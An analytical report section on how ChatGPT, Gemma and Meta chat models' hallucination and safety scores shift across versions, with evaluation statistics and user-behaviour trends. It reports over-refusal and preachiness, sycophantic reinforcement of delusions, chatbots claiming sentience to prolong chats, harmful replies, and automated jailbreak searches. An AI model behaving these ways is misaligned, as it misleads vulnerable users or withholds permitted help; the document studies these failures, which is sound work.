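GPT-5's main model was more accurate than GPT-4o, but it also made fewer claims per reply. From these figures, its average reply contained about 0.6 wrong claims, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o, and about 13% fewer correct ones. A reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error, which helps explain why the share of replies with a major error fell by 44% while the share of wrong claims fell by only 26%. About one GPT-5 reply in nine still contained a major error.

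OpenAI has emphasised harder tests for later versions. One uses anonymised conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new model answers the same prompts, and a grading model with web access checks its claims. This is a good use of complaints, since OpenAI needs them only to find bad replies. A second test contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

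| Version | Compared with | Errors on flagged conversations | Errors on high-stakes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026), with search | Earlier models | −22.5% | −26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without search | Earlier models | −9.6% | −19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | −37.3% | −52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | about −30% | over −60% |
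| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | about −60% | about −60% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), which also includes an example of a remaining error. A user uploads some algebra and asks whether it looks right. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both first answer that the work is correct, then reverse that answer partway through. The older model wrongly concludes that the equation has no solution, while the newer one finds the mistake and solves the equation. This is an improvement, as OpenAI says, but a user who read only the first line would get a false answer from either model.

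Multiplying the reductions together gives a rough guess at best of the total improvement, because OpenAI doesn't say that it used the same conversations each time, and newer models presumably draw new complaints. For the flagged conversations with search, Sol would make about a fifth as many errors as the models before GPT-5.3 Instant.

### What the percentages can support

These results are relative changes on difficult prompts, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that the underlying rates do not reflect normal traffic. A 60% reduction could be a drop from 50 errors per hundred claims to 20, or from 5 to 2.

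Like the Production Benchmarks, the flagged conversations may favour a new model because they are failures of earlier models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and half of their errors are on the same questions. On a test made entirely of the old model's errors, the old model gets everything wrong and the new one gets half wrong. The new model appears to make 50% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. The size of this bias in OpenAI's test depends on how many of the flagged replies came from the model used for comparison.

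OpenAI's third test uses fact-heavy prompts from ChatGPT traffic, whether or not a user flagged an error. In the August 2026 release, OpenAI found that errors on this test fell by roughly 60% for Sol and 30% for Luna, the same as on the flagged conversations. Selecting old failures therefore can't explain most of the August improvement.

The grading model is another source of uncertainty. When OpenAI checked the grader it used for GPT-5, human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader was often right and had found errors the reviewers missed. A grader's mistakes can also understate progress. If the true error rate fell from 10% to 4%, but the grader also flagged 5% of correct claims, the measured rate would fall from 14.5% to 8.8%, a reduction of 39% instead of 60%. Errors that the grader shares with the new model are more worrying,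 because the grader would count them as correct. This could happen if both relied on the same unreliable web page.

The flagged conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice, which may include many of the confident ones. In Huang's study, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month. The high-stakes and fact-heavy tests help because they don't depend on users noticing errors.

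Even if all the reported reductions are accurate, they don't show that preference fine-tuning caused them, because each release changed several things at once. GPT-5.3 Instant improved more with search than without it, so it probably improved partly by using search results better. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as generally smarter and better at deciding when to search. In August 2026, Sol and Luna both replaced the same model, but OpenAI describes Sol as its flagship and Luna as its fastest and cheapest model, so Sol's larger improvement may come largely from a more capable base model. Reasoning also matters, since 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning model were wrong, compared with 9.6% for its main chat model.

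To isolate the effect of feedback, OpenAI would have to train the same base model with and without it and test both versions under the same conditions. The studies of open models come closer to this and suggest that ordinary preference training often makes hallucination worse unless the training data reward accuracy. ChatGPT's progress is compatible with that finding because OpenAI trains on correctness as well as user approval, and other improvements could outweigh any harm from the preference data.

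### An update that slightly increased errors

Hallucination can also get worse when a company updates a model for another purpose. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5's main chat model was meant to help people in distress. When OpenAI tested the updated model on SimpleQA, its hallucination rate was 0.52, up from 0.49 for the 15 August version, and its accuracy had fallen from 0.46 to 0.44. GPT-4o had the same scores when OpenAI launched GPT-5, so the update left the main model no better than its predecessor on this test.

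With about 4,000 questions, a difference of three percentage points is probably too large to be chance, though rounding makes it hard to be sure. The cause is less clear, because the hallucination rate had already risen by two points before the October update, from 0.47 in the launch version of GPT-5's main model. Variation of this size may be normal whenever OpenAI retrains or retests the model.

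The model also seems to have declined to answer about 4% of questions instead of 5%, so the extra errors probably came from both lost knowledge and more guessing. Users may not have noticed, because ChatGPT can search the web and the GPT-5 models had no web access in this test. OpenAI published the results without comment, five months after promising to treat hallucination as a reason to block a launch.

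## Effects on safety behaviour from version to version

Safety is harder to track across versions than hallucination because a model can fail either by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Training that reduces one of these errors often increases the other.

### How correcting one error increases the other

As a simplification, suppose a chat model gives each request a risk score and refuses every request that scores above a cutoff. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

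| Model | Cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| More cautious | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| More permissive | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Better at recognising harm (harmful requests average 3) | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

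Repeated rounds of fine-tuning can overcorrect because feedback tends to concern whichever error is more noticeable at the time. If testers find many harmful replies, the team trains the model to refuse more. If users then complain about being lectured, the team trains it to answer more. Nobody knows in advance how many examples will be enough, so each correction can go too far.

Nie and colleagues report that false refusals by Meta's AI characters passed 30% on internal traffic in versions 5 and 6, before the public launch, and settled at around 20% by version 15. On user traffic, they fell from over 20% to under 5%, with some temporary increases. The internal rate is probably higher because internal testers deliberately challenge the characters. Failures to follow a character's instructions, including refusals to discuss suitable topics, also rose in version 5, from 17.9% to 22.2%.

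Nie and colleagues see the recovery as evidence that repeated rounds can correct over-cautious safety training. That is a fair reading of the refusal figures, but none of the twelve metrics they chart by version counts harmful replies. Every released version passed Meta's safety checks, though harmful replies could still have become more common as refusals fell. The later versions may have been better at recognising harm, or just more permissive.

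### GPT-5.3 Instant and the complaint about preachiness

OpenAI has published more about excessive caution, the other side of the trade-off. In March 2026, it wrote that users had found GPT-5.2 Instant too cautious or "preachy", and that the model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. In one example, a user wanted help calculating the path of an arrow shot over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it wouldn't do, while its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, agreed at once and asked about the bow, the distance and the wind. OpenAI said that the new model significantly reduced unnecessary refusals, but gave no figure.

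OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published the same day, reported lower safety scores on the Production Benchmarks in several categories (higher is better). When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, it also published new scores for the older models.

| Category | GPT-5.2, March card | GPT-5.3, March card | GPT-5.2, May card | GPT-5.3, May card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.857 |
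| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.925 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Graphic violence, later called gore | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.867 |

GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content, self-harm and violent wrongdoing in both cards, which fits the idea that OpenAI made it more permissive. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant also seemed much better on nonviolent wrongdoing and worse on graphic violence, but both differences had reversed in May, which is a reason not to rely on one set of results.

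Even OpenAI's overall summary depends on how the scores are combined. In March, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. A simple average of the eight published scores puts GPT-5.3 Instant slightly below both, at 0.905 compared with 0.909 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI may have given some categories more weight.

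The March card also reports mixed results on health. GPT-5.3 Instant was better at asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty, but its score for handling emergencies fell by 10.1 points. A model that gives fewer caveats might well become less careful about emergencies, though this is only a guess. OpenAI changed other things in the same release, and without a count of false refusals, nobody outside the company can tell how much safety it gave up or how much helpfulness it gained in return.

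### ChatGPT's default model from March to August 2026

OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 release has the best public series of safety results for successive ChatGPT models, covering six versions in one table. The first four were successive default models, and the last two, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced them in August. The failure rates below are the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

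| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 9.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
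| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated long conversations | 18.4% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

With GPT-5.5 Instant, the failure rate on gore rose from 19% to 40%. OpenAI had already reported significant declines in performance on gore and sexual content when it released the model. This regression is less dangerous than it may sound, because the gore policy covers gratuitously graphic content, while instructions for violence belong to a different category.

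The two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant then lowered most of the failure rates. By June, the model was better than GPT-5.3 Instant in every category except hate and extremism, and on extremism the two were level. The updates reduced the failure rate most in simulated self-harm conversations, from 15% to 3%.

Sol lost part of that gain, failing in 10% of the simulated self-harm conversations. OpenAI also found that Sol did significantly worse on gore and sexual content. It names gore as the only category where Luna differed from the June update, but the table shows that Luna did better there.

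Whether the models got safer depends on which earlier version Sol is compared with. Sol was worse than the June update in most categories, but better than GPT-5.3 Instant in five of the eight ordinary categories and on simulated self-harm. OpenAI has since released newer models, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI said its online experiment with Sol showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It had said much the same about self-harm in March and May. Each time, it promised to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

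One reason is that the offline tests and the online experiments cover different conversations. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that its offline tests are close to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. The few people who have conversations like these may be most at risk. The online experiments may also have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI doesn't give their size or margin of error, so its statement is only weak reassurance.

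### Telling a real change from noise

Chat models can answer the same question differently each time, and graders make mistakes, so two tests of an unchanged model will rarely give identical scores. Scores vary more when the test set is small. OpenAI's extremism results are consistent with a test of 53 prompts, in which case the rise in failures from 5.7% for the June update to 9.4% for Sol would be only two more bad replies.

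OpenAI's May card uses an exact paired McNemar test to decide which declines are statistically significant. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the test ignores every prompt where both pass or both fail. If the versions are equally safe, either one is equally likely to be the version that failed on each remaining prompt.

Suppose the new version fails ten more prompts than the old one. Whether that difference is significant depends on how many prompts only one of the versions failed. If the new version alone failed 12 and the old version alone failed 2, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 1.3% of the time, so the change is probably real. If the numbers were 20 and 10, it would occur by chance 9.9% of the time, and most researchers wouldn't call the change significant.

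A significant result can still be a false alarm. If a company tests eight independent categories at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. The gore regression in GPT-5.5 Instant is more convincing than most because it appeared in both the May and August cards.

The size of a change is also a poor guide by itself to whether the change is significant. On OpenAI's August tests for teenage users, Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, compared with 0.635 for the June update. OpenAI reports no significant difference on these tests but treats Sol's much smaller decline on gore as significant, perhaps because the test for teenagers used far fewer prompts. Occasionally a change is large enough to be hard to doubt. In the May card, the score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in connected apps rose from 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

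Statistical tests don't detect when a grader applies the wrong rule. When the larger GPT-5.5 model scored 0.868 on hate, OpenAI found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A similar correction might explain why GPT-5.5 Instant's hate score rose from 0.827 in the May card to 1.000 in the August card, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more thorough way to set a threshold. The researcher starts by testing the same model twice to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou included a check of this kind in an early study of ChatGPT. They found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also that answers from a single version differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the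 time. The check is still useful, though those models are long out of date.

The next step is to work out the smallest change that the test could reliably detect:

$$\text{minimum detectable change} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

$SE$ is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. The two numbers set the confidence and power, as in the earlier calculation for win rates. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

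Kaplan tried this on two small open models. With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points for a model that nearly always answered well and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a fairly serious loss of safety could have gone unnoticed.

When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change the test could have missed. OpenAI's statements about its online experiments would be much more informative if they included that figure.

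Test settings can also affect how large a change in safety behaviour appears. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores for self-interest differed by 1.2 points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice did 30.4 points worse. A company that tests only the reasoning mode could therefore miss a large change. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which it says covers most use of ChatGPT.

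### What independent studies found

Outside researchers have also found newer models that were less safe than older ones. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of four model families that accept images as well as text. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, half with images and half without. Annotators gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the replies were, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of prompts that produced harmful content.

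| Models | Older, text only | Newer, text only | Older, with images | Newer, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4.3% | 26.2% | 6.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% | about 20% | under 3% | about 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 63% | 60% | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 32% | 33.5% | 36% | 35.4% |

The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere it reports overall increases of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude. It also reports a small decrease for GPT on text-only prompts, while the rates above show a rise of 22 points. Both sets of figures show the GPT and Claude models getting worse overall and Pixtral getting better. Different people rated the two generations. A stricter second group would have made the newer models look worse, but that should have affected Pixtral too.

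The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer outright refusals. Ford and colleagues didn't include harmless requests, so their study can't show whether these models had become more helpful in return. Some of the increase in harm may be mild. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to replace some refusals with safe partial answers, which a rater might call slightly harmful, while a refusal always got the lowest harm rating.

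A comparison of two versions can also miss what happened between them. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An automated search looked for prompts that would make each model produce harmful content, and a small language model judged the replies. Mitra ran the search three times per model and also tried a fixed set of 400 prompts once.

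| Model | Success rate after search | Success rate of fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the least safe generation and Gemma 4 the safest, so comparing only the first and last generations would miss the decline in between. The changes also varied widely by type of harm, which the averages don't show. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the attack success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% to 2%, but the rate for misinformation was still 53% in Gemma 4, compared with 17% in Gemma 2.

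The first version of Mitra's paper counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and claimed that the differences were statistically significant. In November 2026, Mitra corrected the rates and withdrew that claim. With three searches per model, the p-value can't be lower than 0.10, however large the difference, because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and the most extreme division and its mirror image are two of them. The judge is another weakness. In a small check, a larger model confirmed only 74% of the replies the judge had labelled harmful.

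Prompts found by searching one model generation rarely worked on another. When Mitra tried prompts from the other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded, compared with 33.7% in a new search. A test built from an older model's failures, as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are, would therefore have made Gemma 3 look much safer than it was.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same Gemma models in *The Moving Target* and saw almost none of this decline. They followed three generations in each of four open families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Gemma 3 scored 1.5 points higher than Gemma 2 on one of the two safety tests and 0.8 points lower on the other. But in these tests a model mostly classifies text or states whether it would refuse, rather than replying to a harmful request and having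 that reply judged.

Across all five tests, scores changed by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next. Fan and colleagues estimated that random variation alone would produce an average change of 2.22 points, so most of the movement was probably real. Nineteen of the 40 changes were for the worse. On both safety tests, Yi improved with every new generation, while Qwen declined with every one. The exact scores matter less than the finding that an older model's score does not reliably predict a newer model's, because all the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer and most of the tests were modified versions of the originals.

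A model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of the GPT-5 chat model, from mid-August and early October 2025. Both tests called the model by the same name in OpenAI's API, which gives other software access to its models. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 graded the replies.

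In August, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was about ten times as common as protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. In October, protective behaviour was more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in the testing probably doesn't explain the reversal. The update for people in distress that OpenAI released on 3 October may have caused it, but outsiders can't see which version answered.

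Results from the API may not apply to ChatGPT itself. When Kirgis and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn.

There is also evidence of long-term improvement. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer models tended to break safety rules less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations. The GPT and Claude families improved consistently, although they were the two that got worse in Ford's study. Instructions to a robot differ greatly from requests for disinformation, so both results could be right.

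Models can become safer overall even when many new versions are less safe than the ones before them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on agentic tasks. Misbehaviour fell in five cases and rose in four, but only two of the changes, increases of 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were clearly larger than the noise. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, found three model families whose middle generation had a problem that comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed.

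### How much of this comes from the feedback loop

Most of these studies provide little evidence about preference fine-tuning, because a new generation usually differs in much more than its feedback data. Gemma 3 was larger than Gemma 2 and the first Gemma model that could process images. Mitra suggests that adding images may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also processes images and was the safest of the four. The decline could also be due to changes in the training data or preference training, or to greater ability, which might give an automated search more to exploit. In Fan's study, five of the eight generation changes kept the model the same size but still combined several other changes.

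Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety. Kaplan cites earlier work in which training on entirely harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Kaplan's own experiment, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct medical advice, but the test used only 35 requests, too few to show that the decline was real. If the effect is common, an update meant only to improve a model's tone could make it less safe.

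Updates within one model line are better evidence about the loop because they probably leave more of the model unchanged. The May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised most of its safety scores, and the October 2025 update also had a large effect if it caused the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found. These cases suggest that a company can correct a safety problem quickly once it decides to work on it.

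The corrections may not fully carry over to the next model. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on OpenAI's offline mental health test than the October version of GPT-5, though better than the August version. Sol also lost part of the June update's gain on self-harm. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The August system card doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the May and June updates, so the gains may have come from something other than new preference data.

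## Whether training rounds keep pace with changes in user behaviour

A chat model can start to do worse because its users change, even if the model stays the same. New people arrive, often speaking other languages. Existing users find new uses for the model, and some look for ways round its safeguards. People also adapt to the model, for example by confiding in it more as they get used to it. Every round of training relies on past conversations and judgements, so a new version may already be slightly out of date when it is released.

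### New people and new uses

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025) and more than a billion users by August 2026 (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026). The newcomers differ from the early users. In the first months after launch, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 only 48% did. People who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese as the languages whose share has grown fastest. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

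People's uses of chat models have also changed. Chatterji et al. used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages by topic. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
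| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. Messages in which people expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything rose from just under 8% to 13.8%.

It is less clear whether individuals changed their habits or new users brought different ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that the move away from work-related use happened mainly within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024 and found nearly the opposite. Copilot users as a group moved from simple look-ups (62.4% of tasks at the start, 49.2% at the end) towards research and writing, but individuals hardly changed. Changes across the user population were about three times as large as changes within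 individuals. Those who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations.

The products and dates differ, which may be the whole explanation. But the mix of topics in a group's messages can also shift without any member taking up a new topic. If the members who mostly chat about their private lives start sending more messages, the group's messages become less work-related.

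According to OpenAI's newer figures, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure doesn't settle whether they changed what they use ChatGPT for, because it is a running total that someone with fixed but varied habits would also add to over time.

If newcomers bring most of the change, a training team can spot it early by looking at its newest accounts separately. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat, the public dataset used in most research on feedback in users' messages, has far too many expert users and automated requests to represent ordinary people. Methods that worked on WildChat may therefore work least well for newcomers.

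These usage reports don't count attempts to get round safeguards. But attackers may invent new methods as companies improve their defences, so *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests whether software for detecting attacks can keep learning.

### How people adapt to the model

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with a chatbot. They came to see it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and volunteered more information about themselves. The study can't show whether feeling closer made people disclose more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar trend outside the laboratory, in 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The participants raised a wider range of topics over time, and by mid-2025 most of them had revealed personal data. ChatGPT changed a great deal over those three years, so the participants may partly have been responding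 to a better product.

A company that uses engagement as a signal could mistake an unhealthy adaptation for success. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Conversations went on more than 50% longer when the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. But a reward for continuing the chat would favour these messages whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

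### Reward models tested on later data

The best direct measurement of how quickly training data go out of date comes from Meta. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the annotator judgements collected to date, and tested each model on all four batches. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that annotators preferred in finished conversations (guessing would score 50%).

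| Last batch used in training | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On finished conversations, the September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when tested on the October batch. On live chats, where annotators talked to the character themselves, it lost nearly all of its advantage, with accuracy falling from 60.8% on the September batch to 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three. Retraining restored accuracy every time. The December model, for example, scored 74.2% on the December batch of finished conversations and 66.9% on the live one.

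The results don't fit well with users' tastes changing so fast that a reward model is nearly useless within a month. The September model lost 15 points in 25 days, and if a steady drift had caused this, the model would have been no better than chance by the end of October. Instead, it did about as well on the December batch, 97 days later, as on the October one. The December model was also slightly better than the September model on the September data. If people had come to dislike what they used to like, a model trained on their newer judgements should have done worse on the old ones.

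Differences between the batches could explain the drop at least as well as a change in user behaviour. Meta kept releasing new chat models, so later batches probably contained replies in styles that the September model had never scored. The mix of conversations and the questions put to annotators also changed. A reward model may also do well on its own batch partly because it has learned the habits of that batch's annotators. The judgements came from paid annotators, so a change in users' tastes would show up only indirectly.

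One hint of drift is that the November model scored 61.9% on the December batch, better than either older model, though it had also been trained on more data. To separate changes in the conversations from changes in the replies or annotators, Meta could have had its December annotators judge the current model's replies to September's conversations. If the September model failed on those too, the cause would be the new replies or the new annotators, since the conversations would be the same.

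The company needs fresh judgements when its reward model goes out of date, whatever the cause. But if new replies are the main cause, each release makes the reward model out of date, and part of the work in every round is keeping up with the company's own changes. This may also partly explain why recent prompts raised engagement so much in Meta's experiment.

### How quickly a company can respond

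A company can deal with a problem before the next training round. The table gives any published times.

| Response | Time needed | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Adjust tone and add simple rules |
| Restore the previous version | About a day | Undo a bad update |
| Add filters or send some chats to another model | Not published, but needs no retraining of the chat model | Block or redirect particular conversations |
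| Train on a small set of preference pairs (DPO) | At least a week, if Meta runs its usual A/B test | Correct an urgent fault in safety or style |
| Complete a full round | One to several months | Change behaviour broadly |
| Revise the written standard, then train and test on it | About five months in the case of users in distress | Change what counts as a good reply |

The first two times come from OpenAI's response to the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users. The estimate for a full round comes from release schedules. Meta released eight versions in the nine months from August 2024, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

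The fastest fixes, restoring the previous version and editing the system prompt, do little when user behaviour changes. Restoring the previous version helps when the new model is at fault, but the old version will be no better prepared if people have started using the product for something new. A system prompt can tell the model to be careful with a new kind of request, but it can't teach the model much about what a careful answer would be.

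The times also leave out how long the company takes to notice a change. OpenAI took only about two days to see that the April update had gone wrong, because the change was sudden and users complained. If a use grows gradually over a year, there may never be a day when anything looks wrong.

### How much traffic changes during a round

A simple model gives a rough idea of how far behind a version falls. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of traffic moves to new uses each month and that the training data are $D$ months old. The stale share, meaning the part of current traffic that the data don't represent, is then about

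$$S = r \times D$$

Writing and technical help's combined share of ChatGPT traffic fell by 19 percentage points between July 2024 and July 2025. That puts $r$ at about 1.6% of traffic a month.

| Age of the training data | Stale share of traffic |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% |
| 2.4 months (OpenAI's average gap between GPT-4o updates) | 3.8% |
| 5 months | 7.9% |
| 10 months (the single BlenderBot round) | 16% |

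The data also keep ageing after release. If a round takes two months and the version then stays in use for another two, the stale share of the data grows from 3.2% at release to 6.3% when the next version replaces it.

By this estimate, monthly rounds easily keep up with gradual changes in what people talk about, and even rounds several months apart keep up fairly well. But the estimate probably understates how much use changes, because it misses changes within a topic. If someone used to ask for help with a cover letter and now asks for help with a message to an estranged brother, the estimate records no change, because both requests count as "writing".

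User behaviour can also change suddenly. Image requests rose sharply in April 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better image generator, and then settled at a higher level than before. A company knows the dates of its own launches and can collect data in advance, but attackers give no such notice. If they hypothetically replaced a tenth of their methods every week, a defence trained on four-week-old data would face about 40% unfamiliar attacks. Retraining the chat model is too slow to keep up with such changes, so companies also use filters. Meta's product, for instance, automatically rejects prompts and replies that its safety classifiers flag as unsafe.

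The model's main weakness is that it treats all traffic as equally important. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share could double without any visible effect on $S$. But ChatGPT was receiving about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.01% would be roughly 260,000 a day.

### A fault that Meta corrected: English replies to Hindi speakers

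Repeated evaluation and fine-tuning worked well in Meta's work on Hindi, which cut replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set. The fault was easy to see in live traffic, and the correct behaviour was clear.

The result probably overstates what users noticed, since the test consisted of difficult cases. Nie and colleagues report smaller improvements in live traffic for endless loops and overused phrases, about 60% for each. They don't give a live figure for Hindi or say how long the correction took.

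Hindi also has many speakers, so failures are easy to collect. India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*, and Meta presumably has plenty of Hindi conversations too. Failures in smaller languages are harder to collect. OpenAI's ranking of fast-growing languages includes only those with at least a million active users, but even a million would be only about 0.1% of a billion users. If they chat as much as everyone else, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about ten in their language. To find faults in Burmese, a team therefore has to sample Burmese conversations deliberately, as Meta does when it balances its data by region and language.

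### A slow response: people in distress

OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had not focused on the growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice. It released its update for users in distress five months later, on 3 October.

The usage data suggest why such a change could escape attention. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, though personal problems presumably come up under other topics as well. Users also seemed satisfied with these conversations. Chatterji's team had a model classify users' next messages as satisfied or dissatisfied. Self-expression, the topic that includes personal reflection, had more than seven satisfied messages for every dissatisfied one, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. A company that focused on the topics where users were least satisfied would have worked on images and other media before personal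 conversations.

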